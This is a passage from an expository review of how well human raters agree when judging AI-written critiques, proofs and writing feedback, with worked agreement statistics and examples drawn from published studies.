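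In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) came closer to having people judge the flaw separately from the critique. AI models answered multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations and explained their reasoning. Crowd workers first assessed each explanation themselves, choosing from eight kinds of flaw, such as incorrect information or incorrect reasoning, and scoring the explanation from 0 to 5. They saw an AI critique of the explanation only after this, and scored the critique from 0 (bad) to 3 (very good).

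In 91.9% of cases, at least two workers chose the same kind of flaw. That sounds higher than it is, because three workers form three pairs, and any one of them can produce the match. Suppose each worker independently picks the most popular kind with probability $q$ and the remaining choices never coincide. At least two of three workers then match with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

This equals 91.9% when $q$ is about 0.825, and two particular workers then match only $q^2$, or 68%, of the time. Workers could also choose several kinds of flaw for one explanation, which makes a match more likely.

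Gu and colleagues report that in 89% of cases, all workers scored the explanation within one point of their average. This test is forgiving, because scores of 3, 4 and 5 pass even though a 5 means the explanation is "completely correct" and a 3 means it has significant flaws. It is also slightly odd, because scores of 3, 5 and 5 fail even though two of the workers agree exactly.

Gu and colleagues report no agreement figure for the critique's score, so the study doesn't show whether workers agreed less about the critique than about the flaw. But they released the individual ratings with anonymised worker IDs, so someone could calculate the agreement.

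The workers' ratings suggest that raters can accept a diagnosis other than their own. Workers rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques as good, but only 81% of the critiques named a kind of flaw that a worker had also chosen. At least 11% were therefore rated good even though no worker had chosen the kind of flaw that GPT-4 named. The workers may have recognised a second valid diagnosis, or they may have accepted a wrong one because it sounded convincing.

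Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the critics were GPT-4 and weaker models. Of the more recent ratings, the expert scores for proof analyses that Shao and colleagues collected for DeepSeekMath-V2 would help most, but they did not report how often two experts gave the same score. That figure would be useful because the scores shaped the reward in training. If one expert would give an analysis 1 and another 0.5, the choice of expert could halve the reward for similar analyses.

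### Agreement that a proof fails

Grades for AI-written proofs provide indirect evidence, because the graders judge the proof rather than a critique of it. But the errors they record are the ones a good critique would have to name.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly of problems from school-level competitions. Thirteen judges marked them correct or incorrect. All had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

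Chance explains little of this agreement, because the verdicts were fairly evenly split. Judges passed 43% of the proofs in the whole corpus. If both judges also passed 43% of the doubly graded proofs, the agreement expected by chance is 51% and kappa is about 0.80. In Kim and colleagues' study, kappa for the correctness of AI criticisms was 0.47, though rejections were much rarer.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. The estimate assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough for one expert to miss may well be missed by a second. Both judges then agree that a flawed proof is correct, and the calculation counts them as right. The true error rate is therefore probably above 5%.

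The procedure also made agreement more likely. Judges could decline proofs they found too convoluted, and written guidelines listed the omissions allowed in a correct proof. After the first several hundred proofs, judges also saw a summary by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which listed possible gaps without giving a verdict. To check whether this biased the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues compared their verdicts with o4-mini's own and found no significant change in how often the two agreed. This doesn't rule out an effect on agreement between judges, because two people who start from the same list of possible gaps are more likely to examine the same steps.

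Raters should be less likely to overlook an error when a critique points it out. They only have to check the alleged error, whereas someone grading the proof has to find it. Raters may therefore agree more often about a critique that identifies a real error than graders agree about the proof. Raters still have to find any errors the critique leaves out, so judging what it missed should be as hard as grading the proof.

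### Agreement on what is wrong with a proof

The 90.4% figure covers only the verdict. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) also asked graders for a diagnosis. Mathematicians wrote research-level questions and graded AI models' answers to them. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 for overall progress and marked eight statements about it as "true", "false" or "not sure". More than one person graded the answers to 18 of the questions, producing 144 paired judgements.

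| What the graders marked | Agreement | Kappa if half the marks are "true" | Kappa if a fifth are "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Useful progress | 75.9% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Invented facts or sources | 74.4% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Calculation error | 70.4% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
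| Mathematical insight | 68.9% | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% | 0.33 | −0.04 |

Graders agreed far more about whether the answer was right than about any kind of error. The agreement rates are as published, but Schmitt and colleagues give no kappas for the separate statements, so the last two columns show what kappa would be under two assumptions about how often both graders answered "true".

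The assumption makes a large difference for the errors. In the benchmark's main results, graders found incorrect logic in as many as 42% of one model's answers, while every other kind of error stayed below 20%. If the doubly graded answers had similar error rates, kappa would be about 0.3 for incorrect logic but at most about 0.2 for conceptual and calculation errors. Graders might therefore agree better about incorrect logic than about the other errors when measured by kappa, even though it has the lowest percentage agreement in the table. The order of the errors is uncertain anyway, because gaps of a few points could easily be chance with so few questions. The gap between the end result and the errors is wide enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

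All these percentages exclude pairs in which either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", so some of the hardest cases are missing. Agreement on those cases would probably have been lower.

The final answer is easier to judge because a grader can usually compare it with the question author's solution. People who judge critiques of code get similar help from a known bug. But graders have no description of the model's errors, so they have to find each one, decide whether it is serious, and then classify it.

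Graders who agree about the mathematics can still disagree on that last decision. Schmitt and colleagues observe that models often cover a missing step by appealing to a "well-known result". If no such result exists, a grader could mark the answer for inventing facts, for incorrect logic because the step doesn't follow, or for both. The grading form had a space for each grader's own conventions and suggested notes such as "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic". A grader who follows such a note will be consistent from answer to answer, but may still disagree with a grader who follows a different rule.

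In other cases, the second grader marked an answer wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists and applies. Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen less with their regular graders, who wrote the questions. But people who rate critiques have seldom written the problem themselves, so they may perform more like the second graders.

Graders gave the same overall grade in 56.2% of cases and were within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. One published example shows how a one-point difference can arise. The question asked for a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain type. Grok 4 gave a formula that still contained a long sum, and the author awarded it 2 out of 3. A second mathematician could accept every line of that answer but deduct a different number of points for the sum.

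### Why graders agree on the verdict but not the error

A proof fails if any of its steps fails, so two graders can reject it for different reasons. Suppose a proof contains two errors, and each grader notices each error 70% of the time, independently. A grader misses both errors only 9% of the time and so rejects the proof 91% of the time. The two graders give the same verdict in

$$0.91^2 + 0.09^2 = 84\%$$

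of cases. On whether the proof contains the first error, they agree only when both notice it or both miss it, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases.

When only the verdict matters, researchers can ignore disagreement about which step is wrong. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had an AI model review each solution eight times and accepted the solution only if no review found a substantive error. A solution would fail even if each review named a different step. This rule is strict, because if each review independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound solution, the eight together would reject 34% of sound solutions. Such a rule is also no use for rating critiques, because raters have to judge the error that the critique names.

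Raters can disagree about the error in a proof even when it contains only one mistake and they all have the relevant knowledge. An example is a short proof, with one mistake in its reasoning, that if 6 divides the square of a whole number $n$, then 6 divides $n$.

1. Since 6 divides $n^2$, it divides the product $n \times n$.
2. By Euclid's lemma, a number that divides a product divides at least one of its factors.
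3. Therefore 6 divides $n$.

The claim is true, but the proof is wrong. Euclid's lemma holds for prime numbers, and 6 isn't prime. For instance, 6 divides 4 × 3 but doesn't divide 4 or 3. The same argument would imply that if 12 divides $n^2$, then 12 divides $n$, which is false for $n = 6$. Applying the lemma to 2 and 3, which are prime, repairs the proof. Each divides $n^2$, so each divides $n$, and therefore 6 does too.

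Any competent grader will reject this proof, but two graders, Anna and Ben, could disagree about which step is wrong. Anna reads the steps literally. She marks step 2 as false because it says "a number" where the lemma says "a prime", and she accepts step 3 as a valid inference from step 2. Ben reads step 2 as a loose reference to a theorem that every mathematician knows, which is common in proofs. He marks step 3 as the mistake because it applies the lemma to a number that isn't prime.

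Neither has misunderstood anything, but they will fill in their forms differently. On Gu and colleagues' list of flaws, Anna would choose "incorrect information" and Ben "incorrect reasoning". On the form for IMProofBench, Anna might mark a conceptual error and Ben incorrect logic. They would then disagree on two of the eight statements because of a single mistake that both had found.

Suppose an AI model writes this critique: "Step 3 is invalid. Euclid's lemma applies only to primes, and 6 is not prime. Apply the lemma to 2 and 3 separately." Anna and Ben could reasonably rate it as follows.

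| Question | Anna (faults step 2) | Ben (faults step 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the critique name the first wrong step? | No | Yes |
| Is the reason it gives correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Would its suggestion repair the proof? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the critique correct as a whole? | No, it blames a valid step | Yes |
| Score from 0 to 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the form asks only whether the critique is correct, Anna and Ben will give opposite answers, and a researcher could easily conclude that one of them doesn't know Euclid's lemma. If the critique had placed the error in step 2 instead, Anna would have approved and Ben might have called it pedantic.

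Giving both graders the same reference flaw would help, but they could still disagree depending on how it is worded. If the flaw is described as "the proof uses Euclid's lemma for a number that isn't prime," both can see that the critique makes that point. With "step 2 misstates the lemma," they have to decide whether a critique of step 3 counts, and a strict rule about location would count a good critique as a miss.

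Researchers could also ask about the location and the reason separately. Anna and Ben would then disagree only about the location, and the form would show that they agree on the mathematics. Dropping the location altogether is riskier, because if agreement were the only aim, a critic could do well by being vague. For example, both graders would accept "The use of Euclid's lemma is not justified", even though it doesn't name a step, say why the lemma fails, or explain how to repair the proof.

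## Judging critiques of summaries and essays

Agreement on critiques of prose depends on the kind of flaw alleged, because readers share a standard for spelling mistakes but much less of one for unconvincing arguments. Graders of proofs, by contrast, share a standard for what counts as failing, though they may disagree about where a proof fails. The best figures so far on prose critiques are for grammatical errors.

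### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write questions about short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles. Models answered with summaries and then criticised them, and contractors made about 47,000 yes/no judgements of whether a critique was valid and helpful. The paper gives no agreement rate for these judgements. The researchers generally shared 5% of tasks among ten contractors, but they describe this as a check on agreement between the contractors' rankings.

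Contractors ranking critiques by helpfulness agreed on around 75% of comparisons, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50 if ties were rare. They agreed just as often when comparing the summaries themselves, which casts some doubt on the project's assumption that a critique is easier to judge than the work it criticises. However, they were told to rank only the helpful critiques, so the rate may leave out the easiest comparisons, between a sound critique and a false one.

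Another experiment gives indirect evidence about validity. Some contractors wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, and others looked for flaws in them, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques that they could adopt as their own. The summary writers then judged the critiques of their own summaries. They accepted 73% of the critiques from people working alone and 71% from people with help, who took most of theirs from the model. The writers therefore rejected more than a quarter of the critiques that another person had put forward, though some may have been defensive about their own work.

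One published example shows how accepting a critique could depend on taste. A summary was supposed to cover measures against the coronavirus but ended by mentioning a rise in hate crimes. Contractors accepted the critique "The last sentence is irrelevant", as most readers probably would. They also accepted a suggestion to rephrase the first sentence to show what the city was working towards, which another reader could easily call unhelpful. The model, trained on contractors' earlier judgements, gave this second critique only about a 16% chance of being accepted.

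### Teachers rating feedback on grammar

Coyne and colleagues give much more detail. They ran three feedback systems in an online English course for second-year university students, who submitted 20,255 essay drafts and received almost 145,000 comments. In all three systems, GPT-4o first corrected the student's sentences. The systems then explained the corrections in different ways:

- The template system classified each change and filled in a ready-made text for that type of error.
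- The simple system had GPT-4o compare the original and corrected sentences and write the comments itself.
- The atomic edit system first split the correction into small changes, then produced one comment for each.

Four experienced teachers rated a sample of 581 comments. About half were comments that students had opened or reacted to, and the researchers chose the rest to balance the systems and the learners' levels. The last column below averages the published results for the three systems across both halves of the sample.

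| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the correction valid? | 0.70 | 96% yes |
| Is the comment factually correct? | 0.65 | 95% yes |
| Does it explain what is wrong and why? | 0.61 | 77% yes |
| Does it give the correction directly? | 0.40 | 94% yes |
| Is it relevant to the error? | 0.30 | 99% yes |
| Does it include anything out of scope? | 0.22 | 1% yes |
| Is it comprehensible? | 0.04 | 94% yes |
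| Does it tell the learner what to do? | −0.004 | over 99% yes |
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| Quality of the highlighting, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 4.5 |

Coyne and colleagues describe the agreement on validity, factual correctness and explanation as limited, and on everything else as low. "Limited" seems to understate the agreement on validity. Alpha tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same, but it reached 0.70 for validity even though only about 4% of answers were negative. If one teacher called a correction invalid, the chance that another did too was roughly 0.04 + 0.70 × 0.96, or 71%. The corresponding figure for scientists rejecting AI criticisms of research papers was 54%.

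The teachers' job was probably easier because they were judging grammar. They saw the student's sentence next to a fully corrected version and could usually tell whether the original had needed changing. This may also partly explain why they agreed on factual correctness, since a comment that explains an invalid correction is likely to be wrong too.

Much of the agreement behind the alpha of 0.61 for explanation, perhaps most of it, could come from the difference between template comments and comments written by GPT-4o. Teachers said that 98–99% of the comments from the two systems that used GPT-4o explained what was wrong and why, compared with 28% of the template comments in one half of the sample and 41% in the other. If the teachers had answered at random at these rates, and each system had supplied a third of the comments, alpha would still have been about 0.5. The teachers may have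 agreed much less about individual template comments.

Alpha is close to meaningless for two other questions: whether a comment told the learner what to do and whether it went out of scope. Teachers found fault on these points at most twice per batch, so a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha.

### Whether a learner would understand

Alpha was 0.04 for "comprehensible" and 0.65 for factual correctness, though teachers answered no about equally often on both. A shortage of negative answers therefore can't explain the low agreement on comprehensibility. When one teacher called a comment incomprehensible, another agreed about 10% of the time, barely more than the 6% expected by chance.

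The form showed the learner's level on the European language scale, so teachers had to judge whether someone at that level would understand the comment. Alpha was −0.18 for A2 (elementary), 0.17 for B1 (intermediate) and 0.39 for B2 (upper intermediate). For C1 (advanced), every teacher said yes to every comment. Agreement was therefore perfect, but alpha was undefined because its formula divides by expected disagreement, which was zero.

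A negative alpha means that the teachers disagreed more often than if somebody had shuffled their answers among the comments. If a share $p$ of the answers is "no", the lowest possible alpha is about

$$-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which occurs when no two teachers ever say no to the same comment. For alpha to fall to −0.18, at least 15% of the A2 answers must therefore have been "no". So teachers objected fairly often to comments for elementary learners, but seldom to the same ones.

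Alpha doesn't show whether one teacher caused this disagreement. It would be −0.18 if one strict teacher called 60% of the comments too hard and the other three accepted them all, and also if each of the four teachers objected to a different 15% of the comments. In both cases, two teachers picked at random would give the same answer for 70% of the comments. A researcher could deal with one strict teacher by clarifying the instructions, but four separate opinions about what beginners understand would be harder to reconcile.

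The rise in alpha with the learner's level also has more than one possible explanation. Teachers may have a clearer shared idea of what upper-intermediate learners can follow, or the few comments they rejected at that level may have been so muddled that any reader would have struggled. Coyne and colleagues don't report how many comments they had at each level, so chance may also explain part of the rise.

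### Correctness against quality

The same teachers answered all the questions about the same comments, so we can directly compare their agreement on correctness and quality. Alpha was 0.70 for the validity of the correction and 0.65 for factual correctness, but 0.45 for overall quality. The gap would probably be wider without the template system, whose average quality score was more than a point below the other two in the balanced half of the sample, because such an obvious difference makes it easier for teachers to agree on quality. Kappa was also higher for correctness than for significance when scientists rated AI criticisms of research papers.

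Some of the disagreement about quality seems to have been deliberate. When teachers reviewed their ratings, in some cases each teacher confirmed their original answer and gave a reason for it.

The students' reactions don't show who was right. They could like or dislike a comment, and 92% of their reactions were likes. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to the comments students liked and 3.83 to those they disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students who explained a dislike all complained that the comment was wrong or that it highlighted the wrong words. None complained that it was hard to understand, although students who didn't understand a comment may have ignored it.

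### Feedback on essays as a whole

Feedback on an essay usually mixes critique with praise, and raters tend to score it as a whole. In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, Steiss and colleagues (2024) collected two sets of comments on each of 200 history essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. One set came from an experienced educator and the other from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). After practising together, trained coders scored the feedback from 1 to 5 on five criteria and double-coded a sample to check agreement.

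| Criterion | Same score | Within one point | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 87% | 100% | 0.84 |
| Refers to the criteria for the essay | 84% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Puts the most essential features first | 81% | 97% | 0.76 |
| Has a supportive tone | 81% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Is accurate | 68% | 97% | 0.71 |

Coders agreed least about accuracy, the criterion closest to a correctness question. This is the opposite of what Coyne and colleagues found, but the evidence is thin. The coders reportedly double-coded 60 pieces of feedback, yet all the paper's percentages are multiples of 1/31, so they probably rest on 31 items. The gap between accuracy and clear directions would then be six items. The kappa for accuracy is 0.71, although agreement was 68%. An ordinary kappa can't exceed percent agreement, so the kappas are presumably weighted to give partial credit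 for near misses, which makes them look high beside unweighted ones. The figures also pool human and AI feedback, so agreement on ChatGPT's comments alone may differ.

Still, accuracy might have been hard to score here because coders had to know the history to judge it, whereas they could judge tone from the feedback alone. One pupil wrote that Rosa Parks had handed out flyers for the Montgomery bus boycott. The educator suspected that it was Jo Ann Robinson and told the pupil to check the source. ChatGPT missed the mistake and asked what was on the flyers. A coder who had forgotten the source could easily have missed it too. The scale also made scoring harder. Feedback scored 4 if one point was "somewhat inaccurate" and 3 if at least one was "clearly inaccurate", so two coders who spotted the same error could give different scores.

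Other researchers report high agreement when they define quality by features that raters can see on the page. In *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026), three English teachers compared pairs of comments that GPT-5.1 had written on essays. After two practice rounds, Fleiss' kappa on 30 pairs was above 0.85. The teachers judged specificity by how much the feedback referred to the essay, and "validity" by how well it matched the scoring guide's description of the essay's mark. Neither criterion required them to decide whether each alleged weakness was real. The comments in each pair were probably also easy to tell apart, because GPT-5.1 wrote them from three different prompts, which varied in whether they included material such as the scoring guide and the essay's marks.

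The teachers also scored 30 single pieces of feedback. Their intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences in the feedback rather than from the raters, was between 0.72 and 0.78 on the three criteria. Like the kappa for pairs, this shows that teachers can apply a narrow definition of good feedback consistently, but not that they would have chosen that definition themselves.

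Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, left more to the raters' judgement. Two of the researchers compared AI feedback with published human feedback on practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Their kappa was 0.80 on which feedback was more specific and actionable, 0.75 on relevance to the essay, 0.53 on overall helpfulness, 0.50 on highlighting weaknesses and 0.31 on highlighting strengths. They compared only 12 pairs, so one changed answer could move kappa by about 0.17, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.31 could come from about three pairs.

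As with comments on code, agreement is high when raters only identify what the feedback is about. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), annotators sorted AI feedback into categories with a kappa of 0.68 on 40 items. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Dai and colleagues of feedback on data science proposals. Two experts compared feedback from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the instructor's, recording whether it was positive, negative or absent on each of five aspects. Kappa was above 0.8 throughout. But GPT-4 also commented on aspects that the instructor hadn't mentioned, so the instructor's feedback couldn't show whether those comments were sound. A human assessor approved 90% of them, and the paper mentions no second assessor.

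### What counts as a flaw in prose

The essay about Rosa Parks and the flyers makes a factual error when it says that she handed them out. Anyone with the source can confirm the error, just as a reader can check a summary against the original article. The essay also contains a grammatical error, "Only the white were on the buses", which most teachers would correct to "white people".

The essay's argument is harder to judge. ChatGPT told the pupil that Parks's refusal to give up her seat was not the only reason for the boycott's success, and asked for other factors. One teacher could call this criticism wrong because the pupil had already given another factor, that the bus company was losing money. Another could call it fair because the essay mentioned the lost money only briefly and centred both its explanations on Parks. The teachers would disagree about how much explanation is enough, even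 though they agreed about what the essay contains.

Of these kinds of flaw, grammar has the best evidence on agreement, from the four teachers in Coyne and colleagues' study. Their alpha of 0.70 depends on a small number of rejections, though, because nearly all of the AI's corrections were valid.

Saunders and colleagues give no separate agreement rate for critiques of factual errors in summaries. They sometimes had contractors sort critiques into accuracy, coverage and coherence, but their 75% agreement rate covers critiques of every kind. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, meaning that the summary had left something out, and judging this is partly a matter of taste. In one example, the question was what was strange about the world in a story, and the summary mentioned that it had an eighth day. The model's critique was that the summary should also have said that not everyone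 lives in all eight days. The labeler found this helpful, but another reader could reasonably consider the short answer complete. There would be less room for opinion about whether a statement in the summary was false.

There is the least evidence on weak arguments. FutureEd's *From the Field* says that Steiss and colleagues had the human reviewers focus on reasoning and argument over grammar, and that smart people can disagree about what good writing looks like. But the coders scored each set of comments as a whole, so their agreement on accuracy covers praise, historical facts and criticism of the argument together.

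Their scoring guide also shows why correctness and quality are hard to separate here. One example is feedback that advises a pupil to address a counterargument when the essay has no clear claim. The comment may well be accurate, since the essay may lack a counterargument, but the guide treats it as poor feedback because the pupil needs a claim first. A teacher asked whether the missing counterargument is a *flaw* could answer yes, because a complete essay would have one, or no, because it isn't what is wrong with this essay.

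## What training, discussion and more raters do to agreement

Researchers can prevent some disagreements, such as the one about the missing counterargument, by giving raters a written rule or having them practise together. They can also collect several ratings of each critique and average them. Researchers have rarely tested raters before preparing them, so it is hard to say how much the preparation helped.

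### Coders who practise together

In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, two coders discussed 20 practice pieces of AI feedback until they agreed. They then separately coded a new sample and agreed on 89–100% of the scores, depending on the question. These percentages are consistent with a sample size of 82.

The rubric had ten questions, each scored from 0 to 2. Most were descriptive questions that coders could answer by reading the feedback, such as whether its language suited the pupils' age, whether it responded to what the pupil had written and whether it prompted reflection. Coders did not have to judge how much the feedback would help or which of two pieces was better. Judging accuracy took some knowledge of chemistry, but not much, because the pupils only had to work out from a table which of four gases could be the same substance.

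Kappa was between 0.66 and 0.88 on four of the ten questions and about zero on whether the feedback gave clear guidance. The paper gives no kappa for the other five, where the scores barely varied. These values depend on very few cases. For age-appropriate language, the coders disagreed about one piece, and the kappa of 0.66 implies that there was only one other piece that both marked down. For clear guidance, each coder probably marked down one piece, but not the same one. The 0.88, for prompting reflection, is presumably a weighted kappa, because it is too high for an unweighted one with 91.5% agreement on a three-point scale.

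The coders also agreed about scientific correctness on all but one piece. But the final scores record no errors in any of the 414 pieces, so this agreement is little evidence that the coders would recognise the same error.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts score 435 AI-written solutions to competition problems from 0 to 7. The experts had a marking scheme for each problem, and before the main work they practised together and agreed on rules for unusual cases. On the 41% of solutions that more than one expert marked, their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. The graders in IMProofBench were within one point 89.6% of the time, but on a scale from 0 to 3. Scores picked uniformly at random would be within one point 63% of the time on that scale and 34% of the time on the 0-to-7 scale, so agreement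 was much stronger among Ma and colleagues' experts. The practice may have helped, but so may the marking schemes and the easier problems.

### Agreement after discussion

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs, 80% of the easiest and 95% of those they had discussed. These are different pairs, so the gap between 65% and 95% doesn't measure the effect of discussion. The 95% also partly reflects agreement the researchers reached by talking.

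Discussion can bring two raters into agreement without making their answers any better. Suppose two contractors judge whether the flaws alleged in critiques are real. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before talking, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the critiques, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). They then discuss the other 32%, and the more confident contractor always wins the argument but is right only half the time. They now agree on every critique and judge 64% + 16% = 80% of them correctly, the same as one contractor working alone. If they had weighed the evidence and settled three quarters of the disputes correctly, they would have judged 88% correctly. Agreement is 100% in both cases, so readers can't tell from the agreement rate which kind of discussion took place.

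Agreement reached after discussion is not independent. To provide independent evidence, the raters have to answer separately, about items they haven't discussed, as the science coders did. Even then, two people who practised together may share habits that a third person wouldn't have.

Second-round figures need the same caution. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that kappa among the experts who scored summaries for SummEval, a widely used benchmark, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. If the experts knew one another's earlier scores, some of the rise would come from experts shifting their scores towards their colleagues'.

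Contact with the researchers can also teach raters a standard. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%. The margins of error overlap, but the labelers had evidently learned to judge much as the researchers did. In an earlier project, by contrast, labelers favoured summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

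### Written standards for new raters

A written standard is more useful if people who didn't help to write it can apply it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tested this for AI answers about the news. Senior experts explained their reasoning in interviews, and staff at the company Forum AI turned it into rules with examples. Two other experts then separately applied the rules:

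| Question | Alpha while developing the AI judge | Alpha on a new set of items |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types is the source? | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Does a state control the outlet? | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.68 | 0.65 |

An alpha of 0.72 is high for something that seems as subjective as political neutrality, but the rules leave raters much less room for opinion. A rater first classifies the user's question, and the type of question determines what counts as neutral. For example, if a user asks for the case for one side, an answer that makes that case is neutral and a refusal is not. A rater who rejects that rule could still apply it consistently. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are the only or best ones, and they note that expert consensus isn't objective truth.

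The study has no comparison group of experts working without the rules, so we don't know how much the rules themselves helped. Agreement was lower on the new items for three of the four questions, but the intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

A similar standard for critiques could state whether a true complaint about a harmless typo counts as a flaw, or whether a critique is correct if it identifies a real problem but suggests a bad fix. A practice session, which the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study didn't have, would show where raters still interpret the standard differently.

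### The same rater, asked twice

Two raters can disagree because they have different standards, or because one of them would have given another answer on another day. Separating these causes requires having the same rater judge the same item more than once. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks of AI-written text contain no data on how consistent human raters are with themselves.

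In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers rated an AI assistant's answers to 35 questions, five of which were repeats. They gave the repeated answers the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.59.

These kappas can be read roughly as shares of the variation in scores. On this reading, 59% was common to the raters, 10% came from personal standards that each rater applied consistently, and 31% was inconsistency. Most of the disagreement between raters would then come from individuals scoring the same question differently the second time. However, only five questions were repeated, and raters who remembered their first score may have given it again.

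The average also hides one clear difference in standards. When judging whether the assistant had done less than it should, one rater objected to 1 of 30 answers and another objected to 13. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this to different readings of the rubric. Better instructions could fix that, but they would do little about disagreement caused by fatigue.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the effect of item difficulty from that of annotator strictness. In its case study, disagreement mainly reflected lasting differences between annotators rather than random error.

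Raters' standards can also drift over a long project. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including the same type of comparison, between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones, in most batches. The share of comparisons that each side won stayed about the same. This check would miss two labelers drifting in opposite directions, but giving each labeler some of the same items again later would reveal it.

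### Averaging several raters

Averaging raters' scores reduces the effect of both inconsistency and personal quirks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that a coefficient of agreement between raters describes the reliability of one rater's scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, which is higher.

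Let $r$ be the share of the variation in one rater's scores that all raters have in common. The other $1 - r$ is private to that rater. In an average over $k$ raters, the common part stays the same and the private part shrinks to $(1-r)/k$, because private errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + \frac{1-r}{k}} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, three raters give 0.90/1.60, or about 0.56, and five give 1.50/2.20, or about 0.68.

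| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If two contractors sit together, or both ask the same chatbot about an unfamiliar library, the second contractor adds less than the table shows.

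Published studies often report reliability both for a single rater and for the average of several. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes, and reliability was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. The formula also gives 0.529 when applied to 0.272, but this doesn't confirm the assumption, because the usual calculation for an average uses the same algebra.

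Stiennon and colleagues provide a better check because they compared the labelers with researchers outside the group. Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The labelers also agreed with each other 72% of the time. If everyone's mistakes are independent, that rate implies that each person reports the shared preference 83% of the time and a majority of three reports it 92% of the time. Such a majority should match a researcher in 78% of comparisons, very close to the observed 77%. Even a perfect label would match a single researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

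Adding items can help more than adding raters when the aim is to compare two systems. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the reliability of a single rater's overall score was a moderate 0.57. But all four raters scored the AI's consultations higher on average than the human audiologists', and in 107 of the 115 cases where one rater scored both consultations, the AI's scored higher.

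### Shared biases and different priorities

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything raters have in common as signal. A shared preference for long critiques therefore contributes to $r$, and averaging over more raters does not remove it.

SummEval shows that one group of raters can share a standard that another group doesn't. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that crowd workers agreed moderately with one another on all four aspects of the summaries, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.51, but their agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.25. Hiring more crowd workers would therefore give a more stable estimate of the crowd's opinion, but the experts would still disagree with it.

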